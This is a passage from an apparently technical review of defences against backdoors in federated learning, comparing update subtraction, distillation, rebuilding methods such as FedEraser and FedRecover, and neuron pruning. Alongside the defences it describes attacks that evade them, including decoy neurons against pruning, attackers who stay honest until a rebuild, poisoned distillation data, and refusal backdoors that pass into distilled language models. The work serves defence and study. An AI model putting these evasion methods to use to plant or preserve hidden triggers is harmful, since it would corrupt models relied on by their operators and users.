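| NAD | −1.5 / −97.6 | −2.4 / −96.9 | −14.4 / −70.1 |
| BaEraser | −0.8 / −98.9 | −0.7 / −98.5 | −9.2 / −91.0 |
| Subtraction with distillation | −0.2 / −98.6 | −0.2 / −98.7 | +0.7 / −94.0 |

The gap is widest on CIFAR-10, where the other methods lower accuracy by 9 to 14 points. But the comparison favours subtraction, because it is given the attacker's identity and the sum of its updates. The other three methods use neither, so they still work for an operator who cannot identify the attacker. However, some of them need clean, correctly labelled data, which subtraction does not.

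### Does subtraction guarantee a clean model?

Wu and colleagues say that subtracting the attacker's updates removes the backdoor. They argue round by round that the initial model has no backdoor and honest updates do not add one, so a model without the attacker's updates cannot have one.

This would be a proof if the updates were independent of one another. But Wu and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that removing one client's update makes everyone else's later updates "invalid". The updates' separate effects on a network's behaviour also don't simply add up. Suppose the attacker's early updates create a neuron that responds to a white square in the corner. If the neuron also responds to bright corners in ordinary photographs, honest clients may adjust later layers to use it, and those adjustments remain after the subtraction.

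The remainder is probably small because honest clients train on inputs without the trigger. The backdoored model already behaves normally on those inputs, so their updates are unlikely to strengthen the backdoor. The ASRs after distillation are consistent with this, but they were measured on particular attacks, mostly with a single attacker and a fixed trigger.

### When there is more than one attacker

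The guarantee covers only the backdoor of the client whose updates the server subtracts. Wu and colleagues tested this with a distributed attack on MNIST, in which four attackers each trained the model to misread a "6" when the image contained one of four small patterns. The attack on the finished model used all four patterns together.

The server then removed the attacker responsible for the second pattern. That pattern stopped working on its own, but the combined trigger remained active after both subtraction and distillation. Removing two of the four attackers was enough to disable the combined trigger. An operator who catches one attacker and tests only with that attacker's pattern would therefore wrongly conclude that the model is clean.

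In another test, each of the four attackers used its own pattern to make the model classify a "6" as a different digit ("1", "2", "3" or "4"). Subtracting the first attacker's updates left the other three backdoors as strong as before. Distillation then reduced all three to a low attack success rate, even though the teacher model still had them. Subtracting two attackers' updates and then distilling removed all four backdoors.

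Distillation on clean data can evidently weaken backdoors that the server has not subtracted. It is unclear why it did so here but not with the combined trigger. The reason may be that the three remaining attackers in the distributed attack all supported the same behaviour, while those with separate targets each had to sustain a backdoor alone. Whatever the reason, an operator should not count on distillation to counter undetected attackers.

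### Triggers in the proxy data

The repair assumes that the proxy data contain no triggers. If an image of a "1" with a white square is among them, the teacher labels it "9" and the student learns to do the same. Wu and colleagues mixed triggered images into the MNIST proxy data and repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. The repaired model was clean in every run when triggered images made up less than 10% of the data.

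Wu and colleagues consider this margin safe even for triggers that occur naturally. Among 6,000 images, they counted 21 of cars with a striped pattern, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used as a trigger. That is about 0.4%, well below the 10% threshold. But the threshold comes from one small network, one dataset and one kind of trigger. It also would not protect a server whose proxy data the attacker can influence, for example by posting images on a site from which the server collects them.

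An attacker in that position may not even need a backdoored teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) altered images containing a trigger so that a clean teacher assigned them to the attacker's class, then added them to the distillation data. The student acquired a backdoor even though the teacher had none. This suggests that subtracting every malicious update before the repair step would not help if the proxy data were poisoned, though Ma did not test federated models.

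*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines whether a distilled language model gets its backdoor from the teacher or from poisoned distillation data. It compares students of a backdoored teacher with reference students that learn from the poisoned data without that teacher. For Llama and Gemma models with the trigger at the end of the prompt, the reference students learned the backdoor almost as well, so the teacher added little. For Qwen, whose student was the smallest, the teacher was essential. Triggered inputs in the distillation data can therefore matter more than the teacher.

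### Can a backdoor pass through clean data?

A backdoor is harder to deal with when it reaches the student even though no proxy input contains the trigger. For ordinary image triggers, the evidence is reassuring. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four well-known backdoors in networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and distilled them into smaller students using clean images. The ASR fell from between 96% and 100% in the teachers to less than 1% in the students. For a patch in the corner, the nearest equivalent of the white square, it fell from 99.1% to 0.1%.

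The same paper shows that some backdoors survive distillation. If the trigger resembles a pattern that is already common in ordinary images, the student repeatedly sees how the teacher responds to it, even when the data are clean. These backdoors kept an ASR of 95% to 99% after distillation. The ASR was 100% even when the student learned from COCO, a different collection of photographs. It fell to zero only when the distillation data contained no images of the target class. An operator usually does not know the target class, and distillation does not help the student relearn a class that is missing from the data.

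In those experiments, the attacker controlled all of the teacher's training, whereas a federated client controls only its own updates. Nobody appears to have tested whether a client could plant such a backdoor. If a client could, distilling from the teacher would probably restore the backdoor that the server had removed by subtraction.

A backdoor also seems more likely to survive distillation when the student's structure is similar to the teacher's. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), such students kept most of the backdoor under the comparison method and more than 10% of it under the paper's own defence. This is a reason for caution about the repair step, where the two networks have exactly the same structure. However, the good results of Wu and colleagues show that a shared structure alone does not bring the backdoor back.

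The results for language models are more worrying. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, but backdoors designed to survive it do. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two ways of distilling a teacher that refused any request containing a trigger. Students trained on text written by the teacher refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than models that had not been distilled from it. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 20% on average.

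With a trigger made of common words, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities had refusal rates of up to 85.5%, although they had seen no backdoor examples in training. A rarer trigger word still produced a refusal rate of 41.5% in one student. Students of the same size as the teacher inherited more of the backdoor than smaller ones did, with refusal rates of 69% against 19% for Qwen and 85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma.

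The repair step also works by matching probabilities, and its student is the same size as the teacher. But a film-review classifier leaves less room for hidden signals than a language model does, because it outputs a probability for each of two labels rather than for every word or word fragment in a vocabulary. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once and did not study federated training, so their results do not contradict those of Wu and colleagues on text. They suggest that the method needs new tests before anyone relies on it to repair a model that generates text. Those tests would also need a different measure of success. Counting responses that contained the attacker's exact sentence gave an ASR of 0% for every student, because the students refused in their own words.

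### How much of the contribution comes back

Even if the trigger no longer works, the student may recover other things that the removed client taught the teacher. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, gives a reason to expect this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original demonstration. A language model that preferred a certain animal generated data, and the researchers removed every reference to the animal. A student trained on the remaining data acquired the same preference.

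The theory behind the demonstration applies to students that start from the teacher's initial weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are. Tang and colleagues found that shared initial weights are not strictly necessary but make a large difference. When the teacher and student were copies of the same small language model, Pythia, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

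In the repair step, the teacher's and student's weights differ by exactly (1/N) Σₜ Δₐ,ₜ, the contribution that the server has just subtracted. If the theory carries over, distillation moves the student back towards that contribution. This is an inference, and the theory deals with small differences, while the subtraction is large enough to wreck most of the image models. A response to one trigger is also harder to pass on than a general preference. Mansurov and colleagues found that test-specific knowledge spread to students through number sequences, but the refusal backdoor did not.

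If distillation restores part of the removed client's contribution, that may not matter to an operator who wants only to disable a backdoor, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that has withdrawn its data. Wu and colleagues argued in 2022 that distillation protects the removed client's privacy because the server does not use the client's data in the repair. But the teacher learned from those data, and the student copies the teacher. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* notes that students often inherit a teacher's membership signals, which are traces that let an outsider infer whether a given record was in the training data. A low attack success rate does not rule out that these signals remain in the student.

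### Whether a removed backdoor is easy to relearn

A backdoor may also remain in the weights without showing in the model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this idea with small language models that had learned both English and Korean. They trained one of these models, the student, to imitate a model that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were nearly identical. They trained a second student the same way, starting from random weights. Then they trained both students on Korean for 500 steps.

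The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that had learned arithmetic. Training the first student to match a clean model's outputs had suppressed the ability without removing it.

The student in the repair step starts from the trained model minus one client's updates, rather than from random weights, so some of what supports the backdoor could remain. If federated training continues after the removal, an undetected accomplice might then restore the backdoor with fewer updates than it would need on a retrained model. Wu and colleagues did not measure this. Subtraction may reduce the risk, because it removes the attacker's changes directly and disrupts the network so badly that the student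 has to relearn much of its task.

Lee and colleagues also propose a compromise between starting from old weights and starting from random ones. They suppress the unwanted ability in a model, make a copy, shrink the copy's weights and add random noise to them, then distil the suppressed model into the copy. More noise makes the ability harder to relearn, but the copy then needs more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. A server could add noise in the same way after subtracting the attacker's updates. This might avoid some of the accuracy loss that Wu and colleagues saw when the student started from random weights, but it remains untested on federated backdoors.

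### Teaching the model to be ignorant of chosen data

Distillation can also remove a backdoor or a client's contribution on its own, if someone has the data that the model should forget. The usual approach is to train the student to match the outputs, on those data, of a teacher that has not been trained on the task.

*Streamlined Federated Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes SFU, a method that trains a student model with three teachers at once. Each client runs SFU, dividing its data into examples to forget and examples to keep. The student starts as a copy of the global model. On the examples to forget, it learns to match a network with random weights. On the examples to keep, it learns to match both the original global model and the true labels, which are the third teacher. The clients send their results to the server, which averages them as usual and repeats the process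 if necessary.

The balance between forgetting and keeping depends on a factor equal to the ratio of kept to forgotten examples, which is 9 when the clients forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Setting the factor to 1 preserved accuracy but did not remove the class properly, while setting it to 50 removed the class but reduced accuracy on the others. Leaving out either of the two teachers for the kept data also reduced accuracy.

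Zhou and colleagues tested SFU with 20 clients and non-IID data. They removed whole classes after planting a backdoor in them. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from about 86% to between 0.6% and 0.9%, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% after retraining. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 83% to 85%, about the same as after retraining. SFU took one or two rounds on average, while retraining took more than 300.

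These are good results for a cooperative client, but they do not apply to a malicious one. SFU relies on each client to identify the data to forget and to train on them honestly. An attacker can include its triggered images in the data to keep, and the original global model, which still has the backdoor, will then teach the student to preserve it.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Forgetting to Witness*, move the work to the server. Clients send it the data they want deleted, and the server trains the global model on those data to imitate an "incompetent" teacher. The loss has three parts:

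- The distillation loss compares the two models' output probabilities.
- The attention loss compares which regions of the image the intermediate layers respond to, because a trigger changes these as well as the final answer.
- The hard loss rewards the student for getting the deleted examples wrong.

The hard loss would destroy the model if it grew without limit, so Wang and colleagues stop rewarding errors on an example once its loss reaches a fixed bound. They also reduce the learning rate and penalise weights that move far from their original values. If accuracy still suffers, clients train the model further.

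The ASR after removal was close to that of a retrained model in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Removing whole classes was harder when there were many to remove. After the server removed 20 classes from the CIFAR-100 model, the model still recognised 15% of the images in those classes, while a retrained model recognised none.

The result also depends heavily on tuning, as the tests of different bounds show:

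| Bound on the loss | ASR after removal (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bound | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 87.7 |
| 10 | 37.7 | 84.5 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 83.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

Only a bound of 15 gave both a low attack success rate (ASR) and good accuracy. The results were just as sensitive to the learning rate, and reducing it from 0.005 to 0.001 raised the ASR from 2% to 28%. To choose these settings, the server needs triggered inputs to measure the ASR. An honest client that planted a backdoor as a test can supply them, but an attacker can send clean images instead, and the server would then train the model to forget the wrong data.

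## Rebuilding the model from stored updates

Rebuilding corrects the honest clients' updates, which the attacker influenced and which subtraction leaves unchanged. The server returns to the initial model, which no client has influenced, and goes through the training rounds again without the removed client, adjusting each stored update before applying it. The two main methods, FedEraser and FedRecover, differ in how they adjust the updates.

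### FedEraser: old sizes, new directions

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced FedEraser in a paper called *Federated Unlearning*, the same title as the later survey by Romandini and colleagues. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals, such as every second round. To remove a client, it goes through the stored rounds in order and repeats four steps:

1. Each remaining client trains the current rebuilt model on its own data, for only part of the usual number of passes, and sends back the resulting update.
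2. The server combines this new update with the client's stored one.
3. The server averages the combined updates, using the usual FedAvg weights.
4. The server adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round.

Step 2 takes the size of the stored update and the direction of the new one:

Δ̃ₖ = ‖Δₖ‖ · Δ̂ₖ / ‖Δ̂ₖ‖

Here Δₖ is the stored update from client k, Δ̂ₖ is the new one, and ‖ ‖ is the length of an update as a vector. Suppose a model has two weights, the stored update is (3, 4), and the brief new training gives (0.8, 0.6). The stored update has length 5 and the new one has length 1, so the server multiplies the new one by 5 and applies (4, 3). The method assumes that brief training is enough to find the direction in which the weights should move, and it takes the distance from the stored update. The first round needs no new training because the honest clients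 computed their first updates from the untouched initial model.

The expected speed-up is the storage interval divided by the fraction of local training that clients repeat. If the server stores updates from every second round and clients do half their usual training, rebuilding should be 2 / 0.5 = 4 times as fast as retraining. In experiments with 20 clients, Liu, Ma and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.4 on census data, 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on shopping data and 4.8 on MNIST. The rebuilt models' accuracy was within 0.61 percentage points of retraining on average. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt model's accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 40.8% when the server replayed the stored updates without correcting them.

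Longer intervals between stored rounds save more time. Storing every tenth round made rebuilding 12 times as fast as retraining on MNIST and the shopping data. But on the census data, the rebuilt model then became slightly better at classifying the removed client's records and slightly worse on test data. Liu, Ma and colleagues suspected that some of that client's influence remained.

The evaluation used membership inference, an attack that tries to tell which records were in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.951 on the original model to 0.629 on the rebuilt one, slightly below its score on a retrained model. This is evidence about whether the client's contribution was removed, but because the evaluation did not plant a backdoor, it leaves open whether a trigger would still work.

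### FedRecover: correcting the size as well

FedEraser still takes the size of each update from the run that the attacker took part in, so the attacker can still affect the result. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the honest clients sent updates of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The later ones were small because the attacker had already pushed the weight up. With one weight, an update's direction is just its sign, so FedEraser applies the same three numbers and ends at 0.75. Retraining gives updates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 and ends at 0.875.

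Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed correcting the size too. In their notation, a client's update is a gradient g, which the server multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts from the model. The server estimates what client i would send in round t of the rebuild as follows:

ĝᵢ,ₜ = ḡᵢ,ₜ + H̃ᵢ,ₜ (ŵₜ − w̄ₜ)

The stored update is ḡᵢ,ₜ, the original global model is w̄ₜ, and the rebuilt one is ŵₜ. The matrix H̃ᵢ,ₜ describes curvature, meaning how quickly the client's gradient changes as the weights change. The correction is this matrix multiplied by the difference between the two models.

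In the example, an honest client's update grows by 0.05 for every 0.10 that the weight falls. The stored update for round 2 is 0.20, computed at a weight of 0.60. The rebuilt model is at 0.50, so the server raises the update to 0.25. In round 3, the rebuilt weight of 0.75 is 0.15 below the original 0.90, so the server raises the update from 0.05 to 0.125. The final weight is 0.875, which exactly matches retraining if the server knows the curvature.

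The curvature of a real network is hard to compute because a model with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, and the matrix differs from client to client. Cao and colleagues use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that works without storing the full matrix. From a few earlier rounds in which the server had a client's exact new update, it keeps the difference between the rebuilt and original models and the difference between the client's new and stored updates. L-BFGS uses these pairs to estimate how the client's update would change given the current difference between the models. The experiments used two such rounds per client.

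### When clients still have to train

Estimation errors build up over the rounds, and L-BFGS can't start without some exact updates. The server therefore asks the remaining clients to compute their real updates at four points:

- **Warm-up.** All clients train in the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first pairs.
- **Periodic correction.** After that, all clients train in every tenth round, because the old pairs go out of date.
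- **Abnormality fixing.** If any number in a client's estimated update is unusually large, that client alone computes the real one. The server sets the limit so that at most one in a million of the numbers in the original honest updates would exceed it in any round.
- **Final tuning.** All clients train in the last 5 rounds, so that the rebuild does not end on an estimate.

With the default settings and 2,000 rounds, each client trains in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, about 89% fewer, not counting any rounds added by abnormality fixing.

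Cao and colleagues switched off three of these safeguards, one at a time, when rebuilding a model after an attack meant to lower its overall accuracy. Each cell gives the rebuilt model's clean accuracy, then the share of client work saved, both in percent.

| Version | MNIST | Purchase (shopping data) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FedRecover | 93 / 88 | 87 / 86 |
| No periodic correction | 63 / 93 | 65 / 97 |
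| No abnormality fixing | 74 / 89 | 86 / 88 |
| No final tuning | 91 / 88 | 82 / 86 |

Periodic correction matters most on both datasets, but the estimates matter too. When the server ran only the exact rounds after a backdoor attack on MNIST and skipped the estimated ones, accuracy was 39% and the attack success rate was 15%, compared with 91% and 1% for full FedRecover.

### Results on MNIST

In the strongest backdoor test, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and the server combined updates by trimmed mean. For each weight, the server dropped the 20 highest and 20 lowest values, which was too few to exclude 40 attackers, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100%. FedRecover and retraining both reduced the ASR to 1% with a clean accuracy of 93%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. In Cao and colleagues' other tests, FedRecover also came close to retraining's results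 on Fashion-MNIST, the shopping data and a set of phone-sensor recordings, with updates combined by FedAvg, the median and trimmed mean.

The 88% saving is relative to retraining in which each client processes one small batch of data per round. Clients can retrain in fewer rounds if they process more batches in each. At 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation on the clients. Which method is better depends on whether the clients are short of bandwidth or processing power.

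*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) measured total running time instead of client work. The experiment used 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, and an MNIST model with an ASR of 99.8%. The table includes Crab, a later variant of FedEraser. The last column gives the success rate of membership inference on the malicious clients' data, where 50% is no better than guessing. Those figures come from a separate test with an attack on general accuracy.

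| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Membership inference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 | 48.3 |
| FedRecover | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 | 58.2 |
| FedEraser | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 | 69.3 |
| Crab | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 | 57.9 |

All three methods disabled the backdoor, but their models were 4 to 7 points less accurate than the retrained one, and two of the methods took longer than retraining. FedEraser was slow here because Zhao and colleagues ran it for all 200 rounds instead of skipping some. FedRecover was slow because the server has to estimate an update for every client in most rounds. Doing this work on the server suits a data centre that works with phones, but not an operator who needs a repaired model quickly.

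The membership figures also matter to a client that has withdrawn its data, because FedEraser's 69.3% suggests that much of the removed clients' contribution survived. This contrasts with the original tests by Liu, Ma and colleagues. However, Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran the older methods with default settings, so those methods might do better with tuning.

### Harder data

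FedRecover's own tests used small networks and fairly easy tasks. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, which trained ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and strongly non-IID data. FedEraser took 1,429 seconds, less than a fifth of the 7,892 seconds for retraining, and its clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 80.0% for the retrained model. But its ASR was 12.6%, while the retrained model's was zero. FedEraser also removed less than retraining did in the BadFU results.

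Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared FedRecover with other methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found FedRecover unstable, with frequent spikes in the loss during the rebuild. It also took longer per round than retraining on all three datasets (15.1 seconds against 12.1 on CIFAR-10). But Cao and colleagues trained for 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, while this comparison used only 40, which leaves little room for estimated rounds between the exact ones.

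Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover also saved clients less work as their data became more non-IID, at least after the attack on general accuracy. More of the estimates looked abnormal, so the server had to ask more clients for real updates.

### Storing less

The stored history took up to 200 GB in the FedRecover experiments. Jiang and colleagues' method, Crab, keeps only part of this history. From each stretch of training, the server selects the 60% of rounds in which the global model changed most. From those rounds, it stores the updates of the 70% of clients whose updates best matched the overall direction. It then corrects the stored updates as FedEraser does.

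Crab also avoids restarting from the initial model. The server estimates how much the malicious clients had influenced each stored model and starts from the latest one whose estimate is below a chosen limit. It could start from round 5, 6 or 7 of 40 with few attackers, but only from round 2 or 3 when half the clients were malicious. Setting the limit too high made the rebuilt model much less accurate, because the starting model was already poisoned.

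After half the clients mounted a backdoor attack on MNIST, Crab raised accuracy from 46.7% to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The attack success rate was about 10%. A perfect model would score about the same, because about one in ten of the images Jiang and colleagues used to measure it already belonged to the attacker's target class.

Storing less does not remove the privacy risk of keeping individual updates. In *PDLRecover*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that both FedRecover and Crab expose clients' histories to a curious server. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the server from the start sees the updates anyway, so storing them adds a risk only if the attacker breaks in after training.

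PDLRecover uses the same kind of curvature correction without a central store. As in Starfish, each client splits its updates into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, but the pieces go to the other clients instead of two servers. The clients calculate the correction on these pieces and reconstruct only the overall result. The rebuild can continue if some clients drop out, as long as enough remain.

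FedRecover depends more on clients staying available. It needs each client for far fewer rounds than retraining does, but those rounds are spread from the first round of the rebuild to the last.

### Missed attackers and wrongly flagged clients

A rebuild starts from a detector's list of malicious clients, and such lists contain mistakes. Cao and colleagues varied the share of attackers the detector missed and the share of honest clients it wrongly flagged, each from 0 to 50%. Missed attackers continued to attack whenever the server requested a real update from them.

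FedRecover and retraining reached almost the same accuracy when given the same faulty list of flagged clients, except with FedAvg when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. The savings in client work hardly changed. Wrongly flagged clients therefore seem to cause no more difficulty for FedRecover than for retraining.

These tests used the attack on general accuracy, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. A separate test used a backdoor, and the attackers that had escaped detection scaled up their updates to compensate for those that had been caught. ASR stayed low, but the server used trimmed mean, which drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values, and the default setting had only 20 malicious clients. The trimming could have discarded all their extreme values even without FedRecover.

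### What the closeness bound assumes

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the rebuilt model can be from the retrained one. If wₜ is the retrained model after t rounds, then

‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

Here η is the learning rate, M is the largest error L-BFGS makes in estimating an update, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss at any point. The first term comes from the different starting points and shrinks toward zero as t grows, because q is less than 1. The second term comes from estimation errors and, for a small learning rate, levels off at about 2M/μ. If the estimates are perfect, the two models converge.

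The proof assumes FedAvg, a small enough learning rate, no abnormality fixing and a detector that finds every attacker. It also assumes that each client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient never changes faster than a fixed rate, and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, curving upwards by at least μ in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. The loss in the one-weight example has this shape, which is why FedRecover gave exactly the right answer there.

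Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not its outputs, so its loss has several equally low minima, while a strongly convex loss can have only one. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, also have kinks where the gradient jumps. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks and rely on experiments instead.

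If the convexity assumption held, rebuilding would be unnecessary. The loss would have a single lowest point, so the honest clients could continue training the backdoored model and it would eventually reach the same point as a retrained one. The fine-tuning experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that real networks behave differently.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between Crab's rebuilt model and a retrained one without assuming convexity, but the bound is weak. It adds up how far each model could have moved from a shared starting point, so it grows with the number of rounds. That starting point is the stored model that Crab goes back to, which means the "retrained" model in the proof starts from weights the attacker may already have influenced.

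### Attackers who wait for the rebuild

Every exact update gives a client another chance to influence the model. The 2025 paper by Wang, Ma and colleagues on attacks and defences in federated unlearning describes an attack called BadUnlearn. Malicious clients behave honestly during the original training, so there are no grounds for a detector to flag them. Once the rebuild begins, they send updates that steer the new model back towards the backdoored one.

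In the test, 20 of 100 clients attacked during the original training on MNIST, and the server then removed them. Of the 80 that remained, 20% attacked during the rebuild. With FedAvg, the model rebuilt by FedRecover had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%, compared with 99% before removal, and a clean accuracy of 96%.

The original attack had failed with both the median and trimmed mean, where ASR was 1% before the rebuild. There was no backdoor to preserve, so the low ASR after the rebuild, 2% with the median and 3% with trimmed mean, doesn't show that either is a fix.

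The paper's other results suggest that these rules do not protect a rebuild. Wang and colleagues repeated the test after an attack on general accuracy that did succeed under all three rules. The table gives the percentage error rate on ordinary test images.

| Rule for combining updates | Poisoned model | Rebuilt by FedRecover, no attack during rebuild | Rebuilt by FedRecover under BadUnlearn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
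| FedAvg | 23 | 5 | 24 |
| Median | 41 | 11 | 39 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 15 | 23 |

BadUnlearn brought the error rate back to roughly that of the poisoned model under every rule. The median might still stop a backdoor, but testing this would require starting from a successfully backdoored model.

Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard as a defence. The server estimates updates with the same curvature correction as FedRecover, then compares each estimate with what that client sent around the same point in the original training. In one version, the server accepts an estimate only if it is no further from the client's recent stored updates than those updates were from one another, and otherwise asks the client for a real update. In a second version, the server checks the estimate's direction and rescales accepted estimates to the typical size of that client's updates.

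Both versions kept ASR at or below 1% in every backdoor test, including the one in which FedRecover's ASR was 98%. They also remained accurate against attackers who knew how the checks worked, with error rates of 5 to 8% for the direction check and 6 to 16% for the distance check, though that test measured only general accuracy.

It is less clear why UnlearnGuard works. It checks the server's estimates, but when an estimate fails, the client sends a real update, and the published algorithm has no similar check for that. The direction rule, as printed, limits how similar an estimate can be to past updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass. This may be a misprint. A simpler explanation for the results is that UnlearnGuard gives attackers fewer chances to interfere. It requires real updates from every client only in the first 5 rounds, while FedRecover requires them in about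 220 of 2,000.

All of these experiments used MNIST. UnlearnGuard's closeness bound has the same form as FedRecover's and also assumes a strongly convex loss and a detector that has found every attacker. The bound therefore does not cover BadUnlearn, which depends on attackers the detector has missed.

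## Pruning neurons when the attacker is unknown

Unlike subtraction and rebuilding, neuron pruning doesn't require a list of malicious clients. It removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, regardless of which client planted the backdoor.

### Why backdoors use dormant neurons

A network that can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task must have spare capacity. Some of its neurons are dormant on clean inputs, meaning they output zero or close to it. Training on images that contain the trigger can make these neurons detect it without disturbing predictions on clean inputs.

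In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested a defence based on this idea for customers who pay an untrusted company to train a network. They planted a backdoor in each of three networks. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as a chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech network misclassify spoken digits, and a Post-it note made a detector misclassify traffic signs. They then pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with the least active neurons.

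Pruning the first neurons had no effect, because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further pruning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) while accuracy stayed high, but eventually accuracy fell too. When the defender stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

Fine-Pruning then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable because a neuron that outputs zero on every training input receives no gradient, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. This probably helps explain why ASRs stayed so high after fine-tuning by honest clients in the distillation experiments. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to 44%, while pruning and then fine-tuning reduced it to 2%.

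Pruning alone also fails against an attacker who expects it. In Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack, the attacker prunes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the dormant neurons as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys first, and on the face network, the backdoor stopped working only after accuracy had fallen below 23%. But clean inputs activate the neurons that contain the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change them. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack's ASR to 0% on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs.

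### Asking clients which neurons are dormant

A federated server has to ask its clients which neurons are dormant, and any attackers among them will want to protect the backdoor neurons. In *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2022), Wu, Yang and colleagues let the clients measure the activations but limit each client's influence on the result. The paper revises one that Wu and colleagues published in 2020.

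Each client runs the global model on its own data, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their average activation, and sends the ranking to the server, which averages the ranks. Clients don't send the activations themselves because these would reveal something about their data, and an attacker could report a very large value for a neuron it wanted to keep.

In an invented example, three clients rank four neurons from 1 (least active) to 4 (most active). Neuron D responds to the trigger, so the attacker falsely gives it the highest rank.

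| Neuron | Client 1: activation, rank | Client 2: activation, rank | Attacker: rank | Average rank | Pruning order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80, 4 | 0.60, 3 | 3 | 3.33 | Fourth |
| B | 0.45, 3 | 0.70, 4 | 2 | 3.00 | Third |
| C | 0.30, 2 | 0.20, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | First |
| D | 0.05, 1 | 0.10, 1 | 4 | 2.00 | Second |

Both honest clients rank D first for pruning, and the attacker's lie delays it by only one place. If the clients had sent raw activations, the attacker could have reported 100 for D. Its average would then have been about 33, and the server would have pruned it last.

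Wu and colleagues also propose a vote. The server announces a pruning rate, each client votes to remove that share of its neurons, choosing the least active, and the server prunes the neurons with the most votes first. At a rate of 50%, both honest clients in the example vote to remove C and D, and the attacker votes to remove B and C. Neuron C gets three votes, D gets two, B gets one and A gets none, so the server prunes them in the same order as before. Voting reveals less about each client's data, but the server may have to try several rates. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments.

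The server then prunes neurons in this order and checks accuracy on its validation set as it goes. In the experiments, it stopped when accuracy fell by more than one percentage point between two checks. A server without a validation set can send the order back to the clients and ask them for the model's accuracy at each stage, though attackers can lie about this too.

Both methods need only the sum of the clients' ranks or votes, so they can work under secure aggregation. But with ordinary secure aggregation, the server could not check that each client sent a valid ranking, so an attacker could again submit a rank of 100 in a layer of four neurons.

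### When the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task

Wu and colleagues tested pruning alone on MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. Each client had images of only three digits, and the layer had 50 neurons. The attacker tried 18 targets, such as making the model read a "9" as a "0". Ranking reduced the ASR below 10% for 5 of the 18 targets, and voting did so for 7.

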